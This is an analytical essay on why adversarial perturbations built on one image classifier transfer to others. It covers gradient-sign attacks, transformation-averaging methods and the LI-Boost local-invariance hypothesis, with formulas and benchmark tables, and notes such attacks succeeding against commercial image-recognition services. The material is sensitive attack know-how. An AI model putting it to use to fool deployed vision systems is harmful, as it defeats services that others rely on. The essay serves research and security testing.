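# Does robustness to small image transformations explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between models?

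## Adversarial perturbations, transfer between models, and the hypothesis

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it, even though a person would still see the same picture. Some perturbations also work on classifiers that weren't used to make them, which is called transfer. Transfer is a security problem because an attacker can build a perturbation on a public network and use it against a system whose inner workings are secret. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability*, tested this on the image-recognition services of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Using a standard attack on ResNet-50, a public network, they made the services' top answer wrong for an average of 55.4% of images.

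There is no settled explanation for why some adversarial perturbations transfer between models and others do not. Liu and Wang hypothesize that perturbations tend to transfer more widely if they still cause the classifier to err after being shifted a few pixels while the image stays in place.

### The loss and its gradient

A classifier of this kind is a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image x and outputs a probability for each possible label. ImageNet, the photo collection that most of this literature uses, has a thousand labels. The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives y. It is about 0.1 if that probability is 90% and about 4.6 if it is 1%.

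During training, an algorithm computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image. This gradient has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 entries. Shifting each value in the direction given by the sign of its entry raises the loss, and if the loss rises far enough, the network scores a wrong label above the correct one.

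The change has to stay small, so in most of this work no entry of the perturbation δ may exceed the perturbation budget ε in absolute value. A common budget is 16/255, or 16 steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files use for brightness.

### Three ways to build a perturbation

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget:

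$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right)$$

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its direction. If the loss is linear near x, this is the best possible choice, because the budget applies to each value separately and changing one value less doesn't allow a larger change to another. The loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which grows with the number of pixels while ε stays fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues used this argument to explain how a barely visible perturbation can have a large effect, since it combines many tiny changes that all raise the loss. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its changes mostly cancel. With 150,528 values, the aligned changes can have up to about 390 times the effect of a typical random set (the square root of the number of values).

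The straight-line assumption gets worse with distance from x, and at a budget of 16/255 it often fails. A natural repair is to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, called this the basic iterative method; later papers mostly call it I-FGSM. Starting from δ₀ = 0, it repeats

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\left(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(x + \delta_t, y)\right)\right)$$

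where α is the step size and the clip function pulls any entry that has left the range from −ε to ε back to the edge of that range. A typical run has T = 10 steps with α = ε/T, so that each step moves each value by 1.6/255.

The third method adds momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, kept a running total g of the gradients from all steps so far and took the sign of the total instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

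$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x + \delta_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x J(x + \delta_t, y) \rVert_1}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_\varepsilon\left(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Dividing by it puts the gradients on one scale, since their raw sizes differ a lot from step to step. The decay factor μ sets how much weight past gradients keep. The method, MI-FGSM, reduces to I-FGSM when μ = 0. At μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally, and Dong and colleagues found that transfer was best near this value.

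### The puzzle of the stronger attack

The surrogate model is the network whose gradients the attacker uses. A target model is a network on which the attacker tries the finished perturbation without access to its gradients. (Many papers say "victim" instead of "target".) For a model f and N test images, each with its own δ built on the surrogate, the success rate is

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\left(f(x + \delta) \neq f(x)\right)$$

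where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If f is the surrogate itself, this number is the white-box success. If f is a target, it is the transferability.

Some papers instead count every case in which the model's answer differs from the correct label y. The two counts agree when the model classifies the unperturbed image correctly, so Dong and colleagues picked 1,000 images that all their models classified correctly. If the target model often misclassifies unperturbed images, counting errors against y overstates the attack's success.

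*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks more than a hundred attacks under common settings. Liu and Wang are among its co-authors. The tests used 1,000 images, a budget of 16/255, ten steps for the iterative methods, and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The success rates below, in percent, are for the three basic methods. The first four networks are convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image. The last four belong to the vision transformer family, which uses a mechanism called attention to relate patches of the image to one another.

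| Network | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 |

An attack's success on the surrogate model is a poor guide to its success on other models. I-FGSM fools the surrogate, ResNet-50, almost every time, but it has the lowest success rate on all seven target models, averaging 19.6%. FGSM fools ResNet-50 only half the time but averages 28.5% on the targets, and it fools VGG-16 more often than it fools ResNet-50.

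Kurakin and colleagues had already reported in 2016 that multi-step attacks transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones, and concluded that single-step attacks were the better choice against a model one cannot inspect. Dong and colleagues found exceptions when they paired four surrogates with three ordinarily trained targets each. Single-step FGSM transferred better than multi-step I-FGSM in 10 of the 12 pairings, but I-FGSM transferred better in the other two, both with Inception-v3 as the target.

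### The overfitting account

The usual explanation is overfitting. A model overfits if it matches the peculiarities of its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. Dong and colleagues treated building a perturbation as a kind of training, with the surrogate as the training data and transfer as generalisation. On this view, FGSM underfits the surrogate because one straight-line step is too crude to fool even that network reliably. I-FGSM overfits the surrogate because it greedily follows each new gradient, so the perturbation ends up in a local maximum of the loss that exists only in that network.

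The geometric explanation is that networks trained on the same task learn similar boundaries between labels around a given image, which is why perturbations transfer between them. But the boundaries are not identical, and a single network can have small regions near an image where it gives the wrong answer and other networks do not. An iterative attack is good at finding these regions. Momentum steadies the direction of its steps, which makes it less likely to get stuck in one.

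Dong and colleagues had some evidence for this. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, they raised the number of steps from 1 to 10 and found that I-FGSM gradually became less transferable while MI-FGSM stayed highly transferable. They also found that successive updates pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without it. Liu and Wang later increased MI-FGSM from 10 steps to 300 on ResNet-50, and its success rate on Inception-v3 fell from 34.5% to 30.4%. They also attributed the drop to overfitting. But the drop is modest for thirty times the computation, so momentum seems to prevent most of the loss in transferability.

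The same idea guided later attacks. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019), for example, presents averaging over scaled copies of the image as a way to avoid overfitting the surrogate, much as adding altered copies of the training photos helps keep a model from overfitting its training data.

Dong and colleagues also suggested that MI-FGSM may transfer better because its steadier updates make the perturbation larger overall. If I-FGSM raises a pixel value in one step and lowers it in the next, the value ends near where it started, so part of the budget can go unused. But size alone can't account for the table above. FGSM moves every value by the full ε, the most the budget allows, yet MI-FGSM transfers better to all seven targets with perturbations that are no larger.

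The other complication is that a single step does not guarantee good transfer. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) tests a one-step attack on ImageNet with a small random move added before the step, and this version transferred at a much lower rate than the plain one. The random move took up half the budget, so some of the loss probably comes from a weaker gradient step, but the result still shows that using few steps is not enough for good transfer.

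A deeper problem with the overfitting account is that it nearly restates the puzzle. Calling a perturbation overfitted means that it works on the surrogate but not on other networks, which is the fact that needs explaining. The account would explain more if it identified a property, measurable on the surrogate alone, that distinguishes overfitted perturbations from those that transfer.

### The hypothesis and its three strengths

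Liu and Wang proposed such a property, local invariance, which is the share of small shifts of the perturbation δ at which the surrogate still errs. They arrived at it by comparing perturbations with ordinary images. Many different networks label a clean photo of a dog "dog", and they still do if the photo is shifted by a few pixels. Perturbations often lose their effect on other networks, and also on the surrogate itself when shifted a few pixels from where the attack put them. Liu and Wang took this to mean that the perturbation has overfitted to both one network's weights and exact pixel positions. If the two failures share a source, then sensitivity to shifts, which is easy to measure on the surrogate, should accompany poor transfer.

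They found the fragility surprising because neighbouring parts of a photo look alike, so a perturbation that suits one spot might be expected to suit the next. The straight-line picture makes it less surprising. Each entry of δ matches the gradient at its own pixel, and a shift pairs it with the gradient at a neighbouring pixel, which may well have the opposite sign. The effects of the entries then start to cancel, as they do in random noise.

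The comparison with clean images suggests that stability across models and stability across shifts have a common cause, but it doesn't establish this. Even for clean images, the two need not have the same cause. Networks agree about a clean photo largely because they learned from the same labels. They tolerate a shifted photo partly because training photos show objects in many positions and convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image.

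The hypothesis can also mean several things, and evidence for a weak version is easily mistaken for evidence for a strong one. The weakest version is that robustness predicts transfer, meaning that among perturbations built on a surrogate model, those that remain effective under small image transformations are more likely to fool other networks. A correlation is enough to support this version. Liu and Wang made this claim when they called local invariance an "indicator" of transferability. It would be useful even if no stronger version held, because an attacker or security tester could rank perturbations without access to the target model.

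A stronger version of the hypothesis is that making a perturbation δ more robust to small shifts makes it transfer better. Testing this requires building δ to survive more shifts, then checking whether more target models err. Liu and Wang designed LI-Boost to build such perturbations by averaging gradients over shifted copies of δ. They wrote that enhancing local invariance "appears to positively influence" transfer. A positive result would give attackers a working tool but would not explain why it works, since a procedure that makes δ survive shifts will usually change other properties of δ too.

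The strongest version of the hypothesis, and the one that "explain" implies, is that robustness is the reason perturbations transfer. Liu and Wang lean towards it in places, as when they call local invariance "fundamental to ensuring the potency of attacks". If this is right, methods that raise robustness by the same amount should bring similar gains in transfer, and a version of LI-Boost that left robustness unchanged but kept all its other effects on δ should bring no gain.

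## Evidence from other image transformations

Liu and Wang's measure moves the perturbation δ across an image that stays still. Most other research on transformations changes the whole adversarial image, x + δ, for example by photographing, resizing or cutting it up. If S is a shift by a few pixels, the two tests ask whether the classifier f errs on

$$x + S(\delta) \qquad \text{or on} \qquad S(x + \delta) = S(x) + S(\delta)$$

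Shifting δ alone moves it to a different part of the object, but shifting the whole image moves the object too, so an entry that the attack computed for a dog's ear stays on the ear.

A perturbation can pass one robustness test and fail another. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network gave every shifted image the same label as the original. Every adversarial image would then keep its wrong label however the whole image was shifted, whether or not it fooled other networks, so this test could not help to predict transfer. The same perturbation could still fail if it moved even slightly relative to the object. Conversely, a fine texture might fool a network wherever it lies on the image but vanish if the whole image is slightly blurred.

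### Printed photos and the destruction rate

The first measurements came from printed pictures. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them. They defined the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly again after a transformation T:

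$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(x_k)\,\left(1 - C(x_k + \delta_k)\right)\,C(T(x_k + \delta_k))}{\sum_k C(x_k)\,\left(1 - C(x_k + \delta_k)\right)}$$

C equals 1 if the classifier labels the image correctly and 0 otherwise. If an attack makes the classifier mislabel 500 images and the classifier correctly labels 100 of them after printing, the destruction rate is 20%.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues compared FGSM, I-FGSM and a version of I-FGSM that targets the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports that FGSM's perturbations survived best in the physical world and the least-likely-label ones worst. Later in 2016, Kurakin and colleagues found that one-step perturbations, such as FGSM's, also transferred better between models, so the link between surviving transformations and fooling other models was visible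 nine years before Liu and Wang proposed it.

This evidence is weak, however, because it rests on a few attacks that differ in more than robustness. For example, FGSM changes every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, and a camera is less likely to erase a larger perturbation.

The destruction rate also has a selection problem, because it counts only images on which the attack worked before the transformation. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, FGSM fooled the surrogate only about half as often as I-FGSM. If FGSM succeeds mostly on images that the network was already close to getting wrong, its perturbations may look robust because those images are easier to get misclassified. At the benchmark's success rates, even if a transformation undid 40% of I-FGSM's successes and none of FGSM's, I-FGSM would still fool the network on more images (59.8% against 49.2%). Comparing the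 attacks only on images where both succeeded before the transformation would remove this problem.

The formula also does not control for the damage T does to a clean photo. If a blur is strong enough to make the network misclassify the clean photo, the network will probably misclassify the adversarial version too, and the destruction rate will be low for a reason unrelated to δ. The rate is therefore better for comparing attacks under one transformation than for comparing transformations.

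Later work with the same measure gave mixed evidence on whether robustness is one property or many. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) covers photographs taken from varying distances and angles, and reports that changing the distance severely disrupted most attacks. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes attacks designed to resist Gaussian noise (independent random changes to the pixel values). These attacks also had much lower destruction rates than ordinary attacks under other transformations, which they were not designed to resist. If robustness to one transformation tends to bring robustness to others, survival under shifts may be one effect of a broader property, and shifts would have no special role in explaining transfer.

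### Attacks that transform the image at every step

Researchers have since built transformations into the attacks themselves. At each step, these attacks make N randomly transformed copies of the adversarial image and average the gradients:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x J(T_i(x + \delta), y)$$

The chain rule maps each gradient back through its transformation, so the gradient from a copy shifted three pixels to the right is shifted three pixels to the left before averaging. Entries that keep their sign across the copies add up, while those that change sign cancel. The average replaces the single gradient in MI-FGSM, and the attacker adds the final δ to the untransformed image.

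The attacks differ mainly in the choice of T:

- The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM), the earliest of them, resizes the image at random and pads it back to a fixed size.
- The Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), by Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, cuts the image into a 3 × 3 grid and gives each block its own random transformation. There are ten to choose from, including shifts, flips, half-turns, added noise and changes of brightness.
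- Block Shuffle and Rotation (BSR) rearranges the blocks and rotates them, usually on a 2 × 2 grid and by at most 24 degrees.
- Spatial Invariance Diversity (SID), by Zhou, Li and colleagues, in *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, shrinks the image to as little as 90% of its size, places it at a random position on a padded background and sometimes mirrors it. It also blends small copies of the whole picture into some of the blocks, so that the object appears in several places at once.
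- FRO, by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, stretches some blocks, shrinks others and then distorts the whole picture as a change of perspective would.

All five transform the image and δ together. *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation*, by Mi, Zhong and Li, introduces the Local Perturbation Augmentation Attack (LPAA), which is closer to Liu and Wang's LI-Boost because it changes only δ. But LPAA's change is far more drastic than a small shift. For each copy, it sets a random 95% of δ's entries to zero and multiplies the rest by 35. An entry at the usual budget of 16/255 becomes 560/255, more than twice the full range from black to white. The attack uses these copies only to compute gradients, and the finished δ stays within the budget.

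The 2026 benchmark includes DIM, SIA and BSR but not SID, FRO or LPAA. It also includes DEM, a relative of DIM that averages over several resizing factors. The table gives success rates in percent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The number of copies is each method's usual setting, and the last column averages the rates over the seven networks other than the surrogate.

| Attack | Copies per step | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | Average of seven targets |
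|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 34.3 |
| DIM | 1 | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 50.9 |
| DEM | 5 | 93.1 | 91.0 | 48.2 | 71.4 | 76.4 |
| SIA | 20 | 94.3 | 83.1 | 50.0 | 83.6 | 81.0 |
| BSR | 20 | 96.8 | 90.8 | 54.3 | 84.7 | 84.5 |

The gains are large, but the attacks use different amounts of computation. Over ten steps, DIM computes 10 gradients and SIA computes 200. Wang, Ge and colleagues warn that many recent attacks improve transfer by averaging more gradients, and they ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use. DEM transforms the image in much the same way as DIM but gains another 25 points, some of which probably comes from averaging five gradients per step instead of using one. SIA also had its lowest success rate on every model when it used a single copy per step, and the gains from adding copies levelled off at about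 20. Liu, Ye and colleagues argue for fixing N across methods for this reason.

The number of copies doesn't fully explain why some transformations produce better transfer than others, because differences remain when the number is equal. Zhou and colleagues ran SIA, BSR and SID with 20 copies each, using a 50-layer ResNet as the surrogate. SIA fooled a vision transformer on 38.5% of images, BSR on 50.0% and SID on 62.9%. In a separate test, they gave DIM as many copies as SID and switched off SID's blending step, and SID still transferred better to several networks.

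LPAA's results are harder to interpret. In Mi and colleagues' tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LPAA averaged 87.2% on four convolutional targets, against about 83% for SIA. But LPAA starts from a specially prepared perturbation, which takes extra computation. Without it, the average fell to 64.6%, well below SIA. This suggests that masking δ during the main attack is not enough to explain the 87.2% average. However, the preparation also uses masking and amplification, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate the two ideas.

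### Why the gains don't settle the question

These attacks average over transformed copies of an image, so their perturbations should survive those transformations. The perturbations do transfer better, which is consistent with Liu and Wang's hypothesis. However, the main experiments on SIA, SID and LPAA measured how often the finished perturbations fooled various networks, not how often δ still fooled the surrogate after small shifts. We therefore can't tell from them whether the methods with the most robust perturbations also transferred best.

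Most of the transformations are also neither small nor local. BSR, for example, can move a quarter of the image to the opposite corner. The Translation-Invariant Method (TIM) is the closest whole-image counterpart to a small shift. It approximates an average over shifted images by smoothing the gradient, and it averages 31.1% on the benchmark's seven targets, slightly worse than plain MI-FGSM.

Wang, Zhang and Zhang removed SIA's ten transformations one at a time, which gives a rough idea of how much shifts contribute. With a small ResNet as the surrogate, full SIA averaged 92.1% on seven other networks, compared with 59.7% for MI-FGSM. Removing vertical shifts lowered SIA's average by 2.4 points, removing horizontal shifts lowered it by 2.0, and removing half-turns lowered it by 3.8. Shifts were useful but not especially important. The test is weak because each version without one kind of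 shift still had the other.

### Rival accounts and what they predict

The designers of these attacks mostly attribute transfer to something other than robustness. The explanations are easiest to tell apart by their predictions for what happens as the attack's transformation gets stronger.

On the strongest reading of Liu and Wang's hypothesis, the strength affects transfer only by changing the finished δ. Transfer should rise as δ gets better at surviving small shifts and stop rising once δ survives nearly all of them.

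Wang, Zhang and Zhang instead credit the diversity of the copies, assuming that more varied copies give better transfer as long as the content stays recognisable. On this account, transfer should keep improving far beyond the range of small shifts, and fall only when the object becomes hard to recognise or the gradients disagree so much that their average becomes unreliable. SID is based on a related argument that a network responds to an object differently at different positions, and that an attack which keeps the object in one place exploits only one of these responses. Larger moves should then help because they bring in more positions.

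BSR is designed around attention, meaning the parts of the image that most influence a network's output. Different networks rely on different parts, and shuffling the blocks is meant to stop δ from depending on the parts that most influence the surrogate. If this explanation is right, a stronger transformation should improve transfer only while it changes which parts those are.

Liu, Ye and colleagues look at the network's early layers, where two transformed copies of an image can produce nearly the same response even if they look very different to a person. When that happens, the gradient from the second copy adds little. Differences that appear only in the surrogate's early layers don't help transfer either. So how much a transformation changes an image's appearance should, by itself, be a poor predictor of transfer.

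The available experiments mostly show transfer rising and then falling as the transformation gets stronger. SIA improved as its grid went from one block to 3 × 3 and got slightly worse beyond that, which its designers attribute to noisier gradients. SID peaked at a 2 × 2 grid, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network could no longer recognise the pictures blended into smaller blocks. The most detailed results are for LPAA. With the amplification fixed at 35, its average success rate on convolutional networks was 20.8% when it masked 5% of δ, 88.6% when it masked 93%, and 60.5% when it masked 99%.

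One pattern in the LPAA results also fits none of these accounts especially well. Multiplying the amplification by the share of entries that remain gives the average strength of the altered δ relative to the original. For each of the ten amplification levels that Mi and colleagues tried, from 5 to 50, the best masking level put this product between 1.25 and 2.5. The best results therefore came from copies that were somewhat stronger on average than the real perturbation, whether they had many mildly amplified entries or a few extremely amplified ones. This might mean that testing points a little further along the direction of δ matters as much as varying the masks.

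Both accounts can explain why transfer rises and then falls as transformations get stronger, so this pattern does little to distinguish them. On the diversity account, the fall could come from lost image content. On the robustness account, it could occur because very strong transformations produce perturbations that survive small shifts less well, but the sweeps did not measure this. If an attack's transfer kept rising after its survival under small shifts had levelled off, that would count against the strongest version of the robustness account but not against the diversity account.

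The direct evidence for the diversity account is also limited. Wang, Zhang and Zhang used LPIPS to score how much five existing attacks change an image. LPIPS compares the features a neural network extracts from the original and the transformed image, and a higher score means a bigger difference. TIM had the lowest score and the lowest transfer, and Admix, which mixes in a little of another photo, scored 0.73 and transferred much better. But SSA, which alters the image's frequencies, scored only 0.34, below DIM's 0.43, and it was the best of the existing attacks in most of their comparisons. LPIPS is also an odd way to measure diversity, because it measures how far each copy is from the original, and twenty identical copies could all be far from the original.

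### Robustness as transfer to altered models

Part of the disagreement may be about wording. If f errs on T(x + δ), we can say either that δ survives the transformation T or that δ fools a different model, which applies T to its input and then runs f. Liu, Ye and colleagues call a set of such models an implicit ensemble. Under the second description, robustness on the surrogate is already a kind of transfer to models made from the surrogate.

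Whole-image robustness may therefore predict transfer to real targets, to the extent that adding T changes the surrogate in the ways real networks differ from each other. A one-pixel shift gives a model nearly identical to the surrogate, so a perturbation that survives the shift provides little evidence of transfer to other models. A stronger transformation is a more demanding test, until it produces a model that no longer recognises objects.

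The argument doesn't carry over directly to Liu and Wang's measure. To shift δ but not the image, the altered model would have to turn an incoming image z into x + S(z − x), which requires knowing the clean image x in advance, and no target network does this. Even if whole-image robustness predicts transfer for the reason just given, any link between transfer and survival under shifts of δ alone would need a separate explanation.

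### Perturbations that work across regions

Some attacks aim directly for self-universality, a property close to Liu and Wang's. A perturbation is self-universal if it works across different regions of an image, and an attacker can encourage this using only the surrogate. The version described by Wang, Ge and colleagues optimises δ on the full image and a random crop at the same time, and rewards similarity between the features that the surrogate extracts from each. The attack is targeted, so it succeeds only if the network gives a particular wrong label chosen in advance, which is much harder than causing any error.

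In the benchmark, this attack reached 100% on the surrogate but averaged only 5.4% on the seven other networks. BSR, adapted to the same task, averaged 27.0%, and an attack that only maximises the score of the chosen label averaged 14.6%. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute the poor result to overfitting, although they also recommend self-universality as a way to improve transfer. The Everywhere Attack, which also targets many small regions, did much better, at 54.0%.

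The low score would count against the robustness hypothesis if the perturbations were self-universal, meaning that they worked across regions of the surrogate's input. But the benchmark reports only their success on the full image, so they may have failed to transfer because they never became self-universal.

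## Two rival explanations: smoother patterns and flatter loss

In Liu and Wang's tests, adding LI-Boost to an attack made its perturbations transfer better, but LI-Boost may do more than help them survive shifts. It may also make δ smoother, so that its values change slowly from pixel to pixel, or move x + δ to a region where the surrogate's loss is flatter. Researchers had linked both properties to transfer before Liu and Wang proposed local invariance. Either property could improve both transfer and survival under shifts, in which case local invariance would be a side effect.

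### What averaging over shifts does to a gradient

Both explanations follow from the formula for LI-Boost's update. As before, S shifts δ by a few pixels, and here it fills the gap at the edge with zeros. An entry of δ then lands on a different pixel of the image, so changing that entry changes the loss at the rate given by the image gradient at the new pixel. If g(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to an image z, then

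$$\nabla_\delta J(x + S\delta, y) = S^{-1}\, g(x + S\delta)$$

As in the attacks that transform the whole image, the chain rule moves each gradient back by the same shift. LI-Boost draws N = 30 random shifts of up to six pixels at each step and averages:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} S_n^{-1}\, g(x + S_n\delta)$$

Unlike an ordinary attack step, a LI-Boost step computes gradients at 30 slightly different images and moves those gradients before averaging them. The attack that LI-Boost is added to, such as MI-FGSM, then uses this average in place of its single gradient.

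If the gradient barely changes between those images, only the moving matters. LI-Boost then averages moved copies of a single gradient, which is the same as blurring it:

$$\bar{g} \approx \sum_s w_s\, S_s^{-1}\, g(x + \delta) = W * g(x + \delta)$$

Here w_s is the share of copies with shift s. The asterisk stands for convolution, which replaces each entry with a weighted average of the entries around it. The grid of weights W is called the kernel.

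The approximation is exact at the first step. The attack starts from δ = 0, and shifting zeros gives zeros, so all 30 copies are the clean image and have the same gradient. If LI-Boost were combined with FGSM, which takes only one step, it would only blur the gradient. The approximation gets worse as δ grows. Before the tenth step, entries of δ can reach 14.4/255, so two shifted copies can differ by almost 29/255 at a pixel. The gradient can change a lot over such distances.

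After the first step, the effect of averaging depends on whether the gradient moves with δ. Some of the gradient depends on features of the photo, such as the edge of a dog's ear, and stays in place when δ moves. Moving this part back misaligns the copies, so averaging blurs it. Another part may respond to a pattern in δ and move with it. Moving that part back aligns the copies, so averaging preserves it, including any fine detail. LI-Boost could therefore produce a fine texture that fools the surrogate wherever it lies, while blurring a single gradient would tend to erase such a texture.

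### Why a smooth pattern survives shifts

A smooth pattern changes little when it shifts by a few pixels. Suppose δ consists of light and dark stripes that repeat every four pixels. A two-pixel shift puts the light stripes where the dark ones were, which reverses the sign of every entry. If the stripes repeat every 40 pixels, the correlation between the original and shifted patterns is 0.95 after a two-pixel shift and 0.59 after a six-pixel shift.

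An attack that blurs its gradients produces smoother patterns. MI-FGSM uses only the signs of the gradients, so the blur affects whether each value goes up or down, but not by how much. Neighbouring entries of δ tend to get the same sign, which makes the pattern blotchy instead of speckled.

On this explanation, LI-Boost's perturbations both survive shifts and transfer between models because they are low-frequency patterns. For example, different networks might respond similarly to broad changes in an image but differently to fine ones. Local invariance would then predict transfer without causing it.

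### The Translation-Invariant Method

TIM blurs a single gradient, so it is a natural comparison for LI-Boost. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) derived the blur from an average of gradients over shifted copies of the whole adversarial image in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*. With shifts of up to k pixels in each direction, computing that average directly would take (2k + 1)² gradients per step, or 225 for k = 7. They assumed that the gradient is nearly the same for every shifted image, which reduces the average to a blur of one gradient.

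Their justification for this shortcut is questionable. They shifted 1,000 images by up to ten pixels, found that the average loss of four networks changed smoothly, and concluded that a shifted image is almost the same input as the original. But if the loss didn't depend on the image's position at all, the gradient would move along with the image. Moving it back would return the original gradient, and the average would contain no blur:

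$$J(Sz, y) = J(z, y) \;\;\text{for all } z \quad\Rightarrow\quad S^{-1} g(Sz) = g(z)$$

So TIM does not accurately average over shifted images if networks are close to shift-invariant. This makes it more useful for testing the low-frequency explanation, because it adds only blurring to the attack.

Dong and colleagues designed TIM to fool networks with defences against adversarial perturbations, such as filters that clean the image first. They argued that defended networks rely on different parts of an image than ordinary ones do. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a kernel 15 pixels wide, the blur raised MI-FGSM's average success on eight defences from 14.5% to 29.5%. Wider kernels gave smoother perturbations, and success levelled off at a width of about 15 pixels.

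Both methods work better when small shifts count for more than large ones. For TIM combined with DIM, a Gaussian kernel, whose weights fall with distance, averaged 41.1% on the eight defences, compared with 29.8% for a kernel with equal weights. Liu and Wang found that LI-Boost did worst when it drew all shift sizes equally often. The low-frequency explanation predicts this result for both methods, but so would most explanations in which perturbations are less likely to keep working under larger shifts.

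### Does blurring account for LI-Boost's gains?

Liu and Wang ran TIM (here, MI-FGSM with a 15-pixel Gaussian blur) with and without LI-Boost on nine surrogates. Combining these results with their MI-FGSM results gives a four-way comparison. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over the eight networks other than the surrogate. The first five surrogates are convolutional networks and the last four are vision transformers.

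| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | TIM | LI-Boost with MI-FGSM | LI-Boost with TIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 28.2 | 29.6 | 41.6 | 34.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 40.5 | 38.6 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 38.5 | 41.7 | 59.1 | 47.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 50.7 | 43.4 | 65.9 | 48.3 |
| FasterNet | 41.4 | 46.4 | 64.1 | 53.9 |
| ViT | 51.2 | 39.2 | 59.9 | 41.8 |
| PiT | 47.5 | 38.8 | 59.5 | 42.9 |
| Visformer | 54.6 | 49.1 | 69.8 | 53.1 |
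| Swin | 36.1 | 46.6 | 61.1 | 53.7 |
| Average | 42.2 | 41.0 | 57.9 | 46.0 |

Blurring alone does little for transfer to ordinary networks. It helps with five surrogates and hurts with four, and the average falls slightly. LI-Boost helps with all nine, by 8.6 to 25.1 points. If LI-Boost worked only by blurring, and any reasonable blur had the same effect, these columns should be much more similar.

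But LI-Boost adds much less on top of TIM, between 2.6 and 7.5 points. This suggests that the two methods overlap, as the low-frequency explanation implies. Alternatively, TIM's blur may remove fine detail that LI-Boost needs. With ResNet-50, TIM lowers success on the surrogate from 94.9% to 82.8%, and adding LI-Boost raises it only to 88.4%.

In the table, combining LI-Boost with TIM gives worse transfer than LI-Boost alone for every surrogate, with drops ranging from 1.8 points for Inception-v3 to 18.1 for ViT. Liu and Wang call the two methods "complementary" because LI-Boost improves TIM, but the table doesn't support the usual sense of the word, that the combination beats either method alone.

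Surrogates that gain more from blurring also tend to gain more from LI-Boost. The correlation between the two gains is about 0.7, and Swin has the largest gain from both. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism, because there are only nine surrogates and both gains are measured from the same MI-FGSM rate, so an unusually low rate makes both look larger.

The gains on defended networks, however, suggest that LI-Boost is not mainly a blur. Both papers test four of the same defences: three networks trained on adversarial images and one denoiser. TIM's blur raised MI-FGSM's success on these by an average of 16.3 points with a 152-layer ResNet as the surrogate. LI-Boost raised it by 10.7 points with ResNet-50, less than its 13.4-point gain on ordinary networks. If LI-Boost were mainly a blur, it should, like TIM, help far more against defences than against ordinary networks. The comparison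 is rough because the papers use different surrogates and images.

The biggest weakness of Liu and Wang's test is its 15-pixel kernel. Dong and colleagues used a kernel of that size only against defended networks. For ordinary networks they chose a 7-pixel kernel, which they report improved transfer in most cases. Liu and Wang tested ordinary networks, so they may have shown only that too much blurring reduces transfer.

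LI-Boost's shifts span almost the same width, 13 pixels, but their weights differ. Liu and Wang's sampling rule favours small shifts, so LI-Boost draws a one-pixel shift 38% of the time and a six-pixel shift 3% of the time. Under Dong and colleagues' definition of the Gaussian kernel, an entry six pixels from the center still gets a third of the central entry's weight. A fair test would blur a single gradient with LI-Boost's own weights, but neither paper includes that test.

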